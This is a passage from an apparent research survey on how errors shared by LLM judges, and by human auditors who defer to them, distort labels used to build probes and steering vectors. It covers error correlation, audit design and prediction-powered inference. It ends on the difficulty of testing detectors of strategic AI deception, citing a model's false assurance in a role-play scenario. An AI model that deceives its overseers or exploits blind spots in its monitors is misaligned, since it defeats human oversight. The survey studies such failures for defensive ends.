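The argument does rule out one kind of mistake. A probe can use a direction that accompanies honesty but doesn't influence what the model writes, and steering with that direction would have no effect. But a steering experiment only shows that the vector changes whatever the researcher measured. If the measurement is a judge's verdict, the vector makes the model write more text that the judge calls honest. It could do this by changing only the tone, as in the earlier example of steering against fabrications.

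A single vector can also have many effects. Ong and colleagues steered with each of their vectors at five strengths and had a judge score every output for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of vector and behaviour showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Most of the variation followed one pattern, with the model becoming either more elaborate or more terse.

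A judge that gives elaborate text high marks for everything could produce such a pattern by itself. Ong and colleagues checked for this by scoring unsteered text, where the main pattern explained 9–10% of the variation, compared with about 64% under steering. Scores from a second judge, from another model family, had a correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's scores. The side effects are therefore probably real, although the two judges may make some of the same errors in estimating their size.

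### Tests that need no judge

Researchers can measure many side effects by counting. A short program can compare steered and unsteered replies on length, share of words in capitals, number of line breaks, and frequency of phrases such as "I'm not sure". Such a program could have flagged the capitals that Izawa and colleagues' annotators noticed. It would also catch the worst of the study's humorous replies, which broke down into long runs of the word "like".

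Such counts have to cover the steered text itself. Izawa and colleagues also ran the MMLU exam, and for five of the six personas the score fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that badly degraded the text. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, did not reliably track the degradation either. The judge detected a problem here that two standard tests that use no judge had missed.

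Counting words is not enough to find a steering vector's side effects. In Ong and colleagues' data, length accounted for at most 19% of them. Measuring the vector's cosine similarity to other vectors in the model doesn't replace a test either. Similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and a vector with low similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests could still affect refusals. The similarity between two vectors is also the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot predict opposite effects. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

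Researchers should test a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and on the same prompts. This helps to separate the steering vector's specific effects from the general disturbance of adding anything to the activations. In Ong and colleagues' test, random vectors changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance cannot explain their results.

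Random vectors are a weak control, however. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random vector typically has only 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along any given direction, whereas the fabrication vector in the worked example has 39% of its length along the tone direction. A stricter control is to steer with the suspected side effect alone. The developer could build a tone vector from pairs of texts that differ only in how confident they sound, then apply it at the same strength as the tone component of the original vector. If this also lowers the judge's count of fabrications, the judge is responding to tone.

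The most direct test measures an outcome that a developer can check without the judge. Many of the reasoning tasks of Venhoff and colleagues have a definite answer, such as the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, so a developer could count correct answers with and without the backtracking vector. Fabricated citations can be checked against a library catalogue. Suppose that a model invents 40 of 100 citations and the judge flags 28 of them. After steering, the model invents 34 and the judge flags 12. Fabrications fall by 57% in the judge's count but by only 15% in the catalogue check, and most of the apparent improvement comes from the judge missing more of them.

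## Can disagreement between labelers reveal a shared error?

Most of what judge models label can't be looked up. A library catalogue can settle whether a citation exists, but no similar record shows whether a reply is deceptive or a summary is good. Since human labels are expensive, many developers have a second judge model, or a panel of them, label the same items and treat disagreement as a sign of possible error.

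Suppose a panel has three judges who are each right 85% of the time and err independently. All three are right on 61.4% of items and exactly two on another 32.5%, so a majority vote is right 93.9% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 generalises this result. If voters are independent and better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows.

Disagreement is also a useful warning in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 questions had been answered by 100 people, and their majority answer was treated as correct. The panel's majority vote was right 63.1% of the time when any judge disagreed and 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous. A developer who can afford only a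 few human labels would therefore find more errors by using them on items where the judges disagree. But the judges were wrong on 29 of the 319 unanimous items, about 9%, where independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

### What agreement proves

Let two judges give yes-or-no labels, with error rates e₁ and e₂, and let both be wrong on a share *j* of the items. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. One judge is wrong alone on e₁ − j of the items and the other on e₂ − j, so

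disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2j

The table applies this to two judges that are each wrong on 15% of items.

| Overlap of the errors | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0% | 30% |
| Independent | 2.25% | 25.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Always on the same items | 15% | 0% |

The correlation in the third row is ρ = (j − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

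Because *j* can't be negative, the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement. Judges that disagree on 20% of items therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. There is no matching upper limit, because two judges that agree on everything may both be perfect or may both make the same mistakes.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that the verdicts of any number of models, each answering any number of prompts, are compatible with every true rate from 0 to 100% unless we restrict how the errors arise. It doesn't help to assume that deceptive texts receive at least as many "deceptive" verdicts as honest texts do, because verdicts unrelated to the truth also satisfy that assumption.

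Outside knowledge of the judges' accuracy does help. Suppose a panel flags a share *w* of all texts, and we know that it flags at least a share *a* of the deceptive ones and clears at least a share *b* of the honest ones. Chen and colleagues show that

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ true share of deceptive texts ≤ w/a

With *w* = 20%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 90%, the true share is between 11% and 25%. But *a* and *b* have to come from texts whose correct labels are known.

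A more refined measure of disagreement also misses an error that all the labelers share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes vote entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous, whether or not the unanimous answer is right.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

If *n* judges have the same error rate and every pair has error correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance for one judge. For *m* independent judges, it is 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

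effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many judges the developer adds.

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted 94%. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Many of the questions were ambiguous, but that doesn't fully explain the correlation, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

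Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 pairs of replies with known preferences.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
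| All 11 of the above | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges had the most similar errors, even though three different companies built them. At an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Among all six strong models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40), so choosing a judge from another company gives little protection against shared errors.

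The effective number does not measure accuracy. The panel of eleven has the highest effective number, but its majority vote is less accurate than that of the three strong models because five of its members are often wrong.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger comparison, found the same tendency. It covered over 350 models, most of them tested on multiple-choice exams. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for developer, architecture and size.

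Random choice is probably too low a baseline, since exam writers pick wrong answers that look tempting. The measure also covers only how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. For yes-or-no labels it would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a measure called κp that covers both. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to answer *o*, and let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct answer. Then

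observed = average over questions of the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o)

chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

κp = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κp is 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 is the maximum.

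The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. κp rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

They also had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%. A judge of this kind is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it is least likely to catch the mistakes of models that resemble it.

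### Estimating error rates without true labels

Doctors have a similar problem when no perfect test for a disease exists, and statisticians developed ways to estimate error rates without knowing who is ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, apply two tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each patient tests positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. In each population, the shares of patients with these four results add up to 100%, so there are three independent numbers per population.

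The six numbers are enough to find six unknowns, namely each test's false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β, and each population's disease rate θ. If the tests err independently given the patient's true state, then

P(both positive) = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

and similar equations hold for the other outcomes. Swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout gives a second solution, which we can rule out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

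Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis tests, with data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well for missed cases. To use it on two judge models, a developer could have both label replies from a weak and a strong language model, since the two sets of replies presumably contain different shares of fabrications. Each judge's error rates would have to be the same for both sets.

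The method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) needs only one population but more labelers. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains the procedure. It starts from a guess at each item's true class, such as the majority label, and calculates each labeler's error rates as if the guesses were correct. It then uses those error rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With *R* labelers, there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 independent numbers in the data. Two labelers give three numbers for five unknowns, and three labelers give seven for seven, so the method needs at least three labelers.

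Both methods require the labelers' errors to be independent given the true label. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable when tests have "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test", though their own example used two skin tests. Judge models are more like the two skin tests because they share failures, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts.

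Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent errors affect the estimates. For example, suppose half of all texts are fabricated and judges A, B and C each mislabel 20% of both kinds. A and B always make the same mistakes, while C errs independently. A and B then agree on every text, and C disagrees with them on 32% of texts. The best-fitting error rates are 0% for A and B, and 32% for C. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of only 0.5, the estimates are 9%, 9% and 28%. In both cases, the method rates C as the least accurate judge, even though only C's labels could reveal the mistakes that A and B share.

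The same ambiguity arises with people. Walter and Irwig analysed three readers' assessments of chest X-rays from 1,692 asbestos workers. They estimated that the second reader missed 36% of cases and the other two about 24% each. They point out that the second reader may be less accurate, or the other two may share errors.

Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on the main set of questions (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on one of the others. A method can model the dependence between judges, but Chen and colleagues' result implies that it then relies on assumptions that the verdicts alone cannot confirm.

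### Judges that repeat each other's confident errors

The judges in those comparisons were all language models that write text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges of a different design make different mistakes. They compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two of the newer judges that work like classifiers and return only probabilities, with three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

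All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from nine datasets with human labels. Two datasets had yes-or-no criteria and covered chemistry answers and health advice. The other seven mostly used ordered ratings, for example of an essay's grammar.

From each of the seven rating sets, the researchers took the 12 wrong ratings about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would be expected to produce a rate of 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the language models repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%.

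The higher-priced version of each language model repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often as the cheaper version did, at 94.8% overall. A developer who sends only Jev's uncertain verdicts to a second judge would never check these errors, and one who also sends the confident verdicts would see almost no disagreement on them.

The judges also agreed with each other more than with people. The table gives the agreement between Jev and the three language models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column compares individual human raters with the average of the others.

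| Material | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not measured |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a given topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies by a given persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

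Human inconsistency accounts for part of the gap. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the human labels more closely than the raters agreed with each other.

Combining judges barely improved accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a classifier first and sent its low-confidence items to one of the inexpensive language models. This beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the test items to choose the confidence cutoff. The main benefit of this setup was saving money. Majority votes also did not reliably beat the most accurate judge.

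Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On six of the seven rating sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Human raters put 36.3% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the language models put more than 4.2% there. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how good an essay has to be for a 4. If so, judges that read only the criteria would all differ from the human labels in the same direction.

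Such conventions can't easily explain the whole result, because the 50.3% baseline already allows for a general tendency to rate low. But on sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The 96.0% is therefore strong evidence that the judges share a view, but weaker evidence that the view is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory and suggest testing it by giving the judges the raters' original instructions and sample essays.

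The Decider complicates the explanation because it read the same criteria as the other judges but, with one way of asking the question, matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as human raters did (51.4%). It is also partly a derived tool, since its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative of GPT-5.6 Luna, to label an undisclosed number of synthetic examples. This may be one reason for its shared errors.

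### The swap test

Comparing judges shows where their labels differ, but a developer also needs to know whether the differences reach the finished tool. A swap test answers this by building the same tool twice with labels from two unrelated judges:

1. Have judge B relabel the texts that judge A labelled, then train a second copy of the tool with the same base model and settings.
2. Train two more copies on different random samples of A's labels, to see how much copies differ by chance.
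3. Compare the directions of the A and B copies, and their verdicts on new texts.
4. Send the texts on which the two copies disagree to people who have not seen either verdict.

In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, let judge A be the one that misses confident fabrications, with the vector (1.54, −0.66), and judge B the one that misses the same number at random, with the vector (1.54, 0). Subtracting B's vector from A's cancels what they share and leaves (0, −0.66), which lies entirely along the tone axis. Real activations have no labelled tone axis, but the developer could read the texts that lie furthest along the difference vector and look for a pattern.

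With the same noise as before, probes built from the two vectors disagree on about 120 of the 1,000 texts. Around 45 of those are confident fabrications that only A's probe misses, and 29 are hesitant honest texts that only A's probe flags. Someone reading all 120 could well notice that tone matters. Both probes are wrong on about 124 other texts, none of which the test flags. If B had the same bias as A, the two vectors would be identical and the test would find nothing.

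| Source of the error | Can swapping the judge reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A preference that only one judge has, including preference leakage | Yes |
| A preference that both judges share | No |
| The base model that both copies use | No, the developer has to swap the base model |
| Misleading instructions given to both judges | No, the developer has to rewrite them for one judge |
| Two properties that always coincide in the texts | No, the developer has to add texts that separate them |

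A weaker second judge can expose more of the first judge's errors, but it also creates many more disagreements to check. We can estimate this trade-off from the averages that Hossain and colleagues report. Suppose judge A mislabels 80 of 1,000 items. A second strong judge with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.56 would disagree with A on 65 items, including 32 of A's 80 errors. Strong and small open models had an error correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong 34% of the time. One of them would disagree with A on about 348 items, including 44 of A's errors. People would have to check about five times as many items to find 12 more errors, and 36 would still go undetected.

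Obeso and colleagues did part of a swap test by having a second Claude model relabel some answers, but they did not train a probe on the new labels.

### Predicting failures from the judge's activations

Another approach needs no second judge. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a biased verdict in the judge's own activations. They added seven kinds of cue to the answers to 4,500 questions, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The cues didn't change the facts in an answer, so a fair judge should have given it the same score with and without them. On average, negative cues lowered the scores given by all seven judges tested.

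The researchers then found activation directions in the middle and later layers of three open models that separated cued answers from clean ones. Adding such a direction to a clean answer's activations changed its score much as the cue had, and subtracting it from a cued answer's activations brought the score back near its original value. Random vectors of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect.

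A simple classifier that used only the activations along these directions predicted whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point out of ten. Its AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of its training, compared with 0.63 for a language model given the text. A more complex classifier did better on benchmarks included in training (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

This method could in principle catch a bias that every available judge shares, because it does not depend on disagreement. But it requires access to the judge's activations, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models. It may also succeed partly by recognising the planted cues, since activations separated cued from clean answers almost perfectly (AUC about 0.97).

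Xu and colleagues also define a failure as a change in the judge's own score. If a judge gives a fabricated citation 9 out of 10 both with and without the cue, the method counts both verdicts as fair. It can therefore detect judgments that a known cue has distorted, but not those that were already wrong without the cue.

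## Can human audits break the circle?

When every available judge makes the same mistake, comparing judges cannot reveal it. Human audits can, if people make their mistakes on different items. Suppose a judge mislabels 15% of items and careful people mislabel 10%, independently of the judge. Both are then wrong on 1.5% of items, so people disagree with the judge on 90% of its errors. They also disagree with it on some items it labeled correctly, which brings the total to 22% of items, and someone has to work out which label is right for each.

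A developer can also test a probe or reward model on the human labels, which isn't circular because the judge didn't produce them. Both benefits shrink if the judge's labels influence the auditors' labels, which happens easily.

### How auditors lose their independence

Some audits show reviewers the judge's decisions. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers see a first judge's suggested labels and highlighted claims. The reviewers' own labels then serve as the trusted reference for selecting judges. To limit how much reviewers defer to the first judge, the system has them pick a label from a list instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. Showing the judge's reasons probably makes reviewers defer more, since they see only an argument for the label.

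Auditors who follow the judge's rubric will repeat any error in it. A careful person following the instructions for the hallucination labels, for example, would also reject true but obscure claims. These auditors can still catch errors that come from a judge's unwritten preferences, because judges often depart from their rubrics. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four older judges score replies on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. To catch errors in the rubric itself, some auditors should work without it and answer the underlying question, such as whether a claim is true.

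Auditors can also miss a judge's errors when both rely on the same evidence. If both use the first web page that a search returns, an error on that page misleads them both. An auditor who consults the original document or a specialist database might notice the error.

The judge may also have selected the items that auditors see, as GPT-4o did in the study of high-stakes probes. Drawing the audit set before any filtering avoids this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated on those scores supplied the reference labels for the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

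A tool's developers are convenient auditors, but they hope for a particular result and share the definitions behind the tool. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two authors relabeled items in shuffled order, without seeing the original labels or the language models' labels. This prevents anchoring, but only outsiders can show whether the authors interpret the guidelines unusually.

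### How far suggestions sway annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers to measure the effect of showing people a model's labels. In the main task, five workers read each of 200 quotes from New York community discussions about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it.

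Without suggestions, annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. With GPT-4's suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on which of three presentations they saw. Assuming they kept every theme they would have chosen anyway, they accepted 68% to 78% of the rest. The effect was about as large when the interface disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. Two of the three presentations required annotators to select every label themselves, much as in *Project Kaleidoscope*, so that requirement is probably too weak a safeguard.

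The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The number of quotes assigned to the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Annotators worked no faster with suggestions, but reported more confidence in their answers.

These themes are subjective, and unaided annotators often disagreed about them, so some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. Experts answering a factual question may also defer less. But if auditors accepted a judge's wrong labels at this rate, a judge with a 15% error rate would appear to have an error rate of only 3% to 5%.

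### How many items an audit needs

Small audits give imprecise results even when the auditors are independent. The 50-item audit of the hallucination probes' labels found 84% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 92%. With 200 items, the same agreement rate would give an interval of 78% to 88%.

Finding a blind spot takes more items than estimating an average. If a blind spot covers a share *s* of all items, then

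chance that *n* random items include none of it = (1 − s)ⁿ

If a blind spot affects 2% of items, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. An auditor needs to check 149 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because one odd case is easy to dismiss as a slip, the auditor may need several to recognise a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three requires 313 items.

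Auditors can check far fewer replies if they sample from the group that contains the blind spot. Suppose the blind spot covers 2% of all replies, and all of these are among the 5% that cite court rulings. It then covers 40% of the replies that cite rulings, so a random sample of ten of them would miss it only 0.6% of the time.

### What overall agreement hides

A judge that agrees with people on 98% of items could be wrong about every item of one kind. Its errors can also distort comparisons between models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. At 95% agreement, it could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so its ranking is only guaranteed to be right if the models' true scores differ by more than 10 points.

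Dorner and colleagues also generalise the earlier example of a correct probe that scores lower than a copy of its judge. If several yes-or-no classifiers are right wherever the judge is right, ranking them by agreement with the judge reverses their order by true accuracy. Every extra item that a better classifier gets right is one the judge got wrong, so it lowers the classifier's agreement with the judge.

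Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a case in which six language models scored 860 real essays on four topics. Their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). On samples of 30 essays per topic, the models agreed fairly well with trained human raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics. The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

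In Arawjo's simulations of ordered ratings, false findings like this were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that noise in a judge's ratings hides its bias, so a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge is consistent.

### Choosing which items to audit

A developer can divide an audit between several purposes. The following split is hypothetical.

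| Part of the audit | Items | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything | 150 | Estimate the overall error rate |
| Ten from each of ten combinations of topic and style | 100 | Find errors concentrated in one group |
| Items on which the tool and the judge differ | 50 | Learn which of them is right more often |
| Items on which the tool and all judges agree | 50 | Look for shared errors |

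The items on which two copies of a tool disagree in a swap test also belong in the third part.

Nahum and colleagues found that auditing disagreements was an efficient way to check four datasets for human labelling errors. They re-examined only the items on which a group of language models contradicted the original label. The original label was wrong on 28% to 62% of those items, depending on the dataset, so neither the models nor the original labels were reliably right. These errors made up 6% to 21% of all the items sampled. The audit left in place any errors that the models shared with the original labels, so the true error rates may be higher.

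The last row of the table covers such shared errors, but checking 50 items can only rule out a high error rate. If people find no errors in those 50, the error rate for items of this kind could still be almost 6%.

Results from a targeted sample need weighting to give the judge's overall error rate. Suppose confident replies make up 10% of all replies but half of the audit, and the judge is wrong about 30% of them and 4% of the others. The raw error rate in the audit is 17%, but the overall rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6%.

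### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct a judge's average over a large set of items with a small random audit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from older methods for sample surveys. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = judge's average over the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) over the audited items

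Suppose a judge marks 12% of 10,000 replies as deceptive. People and the judge then both label another 400 replies drawn at random from the same source.

| | Judge: deceptive | Judge: honest |
|---|---|---|
| People: deceptive | 38 | 30 |
| People: honest | 6 | 326 |

The judge missed 30 deceptive replies and raised 6 false alarms, so its rate is too low by 24/400, or 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% + 6% = 18%. With *n* audited items and *N* in the large set, the 95% confidence interval is

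corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

where a gap is the human label minus the judge's. This gives 15% to 21%. The judge's labels alone would give a misleadingly narrow 11.4% to 12.6%. The 400 human labels alone would give 17%, with an interval of 13% to 21%. The combined estimate is more precise because the first term depends on how much people and judge differ, which varies less than the human labels themselves.

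The developer can correct for the judge's errors without knowing why they occur. Arawjo shows this with a simulated judge that favours long answers. A new prompt improved an assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower. Human labels for 15 items per version corrected the estimate to an improvement of 1.43 points.

The method does require a suitable sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions for AI evaluation assume that earlier answers don't affect which items are sampled, though some newer ones let researchers choose items as results come in. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the audited items, because the judge will then appear more accurate on those items than on others.

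### Why a corrected average does not correct a tool

Correcting the average doesn't change the labels in the large set. In the example, the developer learns that about 18% of replies are deceptive, but not which ones the judge missed. A probe trained on the 10,000 labels will be the same as before.

The average can be right even when the labels would produce a biased tool. Suppose a judge misses 30 confident deceptive replies and wrongly flags 30 hesitant honest ones. The errors cancel, so the estimated rate of deception needs no correction, but a steering vector built from those labels would still point partly towards hesitancy.

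Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for logistic regression, the usual form of a probe. In principle, this could correct a probe's weights, but it requires a separate estimate of how the judge's errors relate to each activation. Applying the same idea to the difference-of-means vector in the example of fabricated texts gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose each text had 4,096 activations with the same noise as before. Correcting the vector with 400 audited texts would add a random error about 2.5 times as long as the true vector.

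A small audit is therefore better suited to testing a tool or finding the property that the judge's errors correlate with. Once the developer knows that this property is tone, they can have people relabel the confident texts or build matched pairs that separate tone from honesty.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Later versions of prediction-powered inference give the judge's labels an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero if they tell us little about the human ones. The saving then depends on the correlation ρ between the two. Arawjo uses the formula

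effective number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where *N* is now the total number of items. With 50 human labels among 1,000 items and ρ² = 0.4, the result is about 81. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the share of human labels saved is simply ρ², a rule of thumb that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also derives. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels for each group compared. Below 0.2, he considers the judge not worth using.

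Experiments with real judges support combining model labels with human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems. With a language model's scores alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Adding a small number of human scores raised this to nearly 95%, and the intervals were narrower than with human scores alone. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal gain from the standard weighted method on comparisons where the models' preferences correlated weakly with people's.

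Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no better than the model under test, no unbiased correction method for right-or-wrong scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many labels the judge provides. So to properly test a probe that may be more accurate than its judge, a developer still needs at least half as many human labels as they would without a judge.

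### When people disagree or share the judge's bias

Human labels contain errors too. Nahum and colleagues found labeling errors in established benchmarks, and when their language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the models were right over two thirds of the time. However, random human errors, like a judge's random errors, mostly make an audit less precise and do not change which probe scores higher on average. Having several people label each item reduces these errors, and reporting how often they agree shows how many remain.

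Shared biases are more serious, since adding people with the same bias doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, the judge labelled 350 of 1,000 texts as fabricated when 500 were, missing 150 confident fabrications. If the auditors missed 50 of those 150, prediction-powered inference would raise the estimate from 35% to 45%, still 5 percentage points below the true rate. The audit improves the estimate because the auditors have less of the bias than the judge.

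If human auditors and the judge both prefer long answers, the audit may not reveal the preference. Developers can reduce this problem by asking auditors about one factual claim at a time, trimming both answers to a similar length, or giving auditors sources and enough time to check them. A preference for length is a bias if the question is which answer is correct, but not if it is which answer people like.

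### When people cannot judge the matter

More raters or better instructions may not help if the text lacks the information needed to label it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To label a transcript for this kind of deception, raters have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

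Smith and colleagues describe three obstacles. Some misleading behaviour may be closer to a reflex than a strategy, as when researchers train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. Some may be role-play. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the prompt casts the model as an agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance surrounded by descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to dissuade, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

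Even if a judge model and a panel of people all labelled the MASK reply deceptive, their agreement would not settle whether the model that wrote it intended to deceive anyone. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and observe how that model's behaviour changes.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent | Examples are easier to produce | Someone still has to establish what the model believes |
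| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive is clear evidence | Deception that the model does not write down gets the label "honest" |
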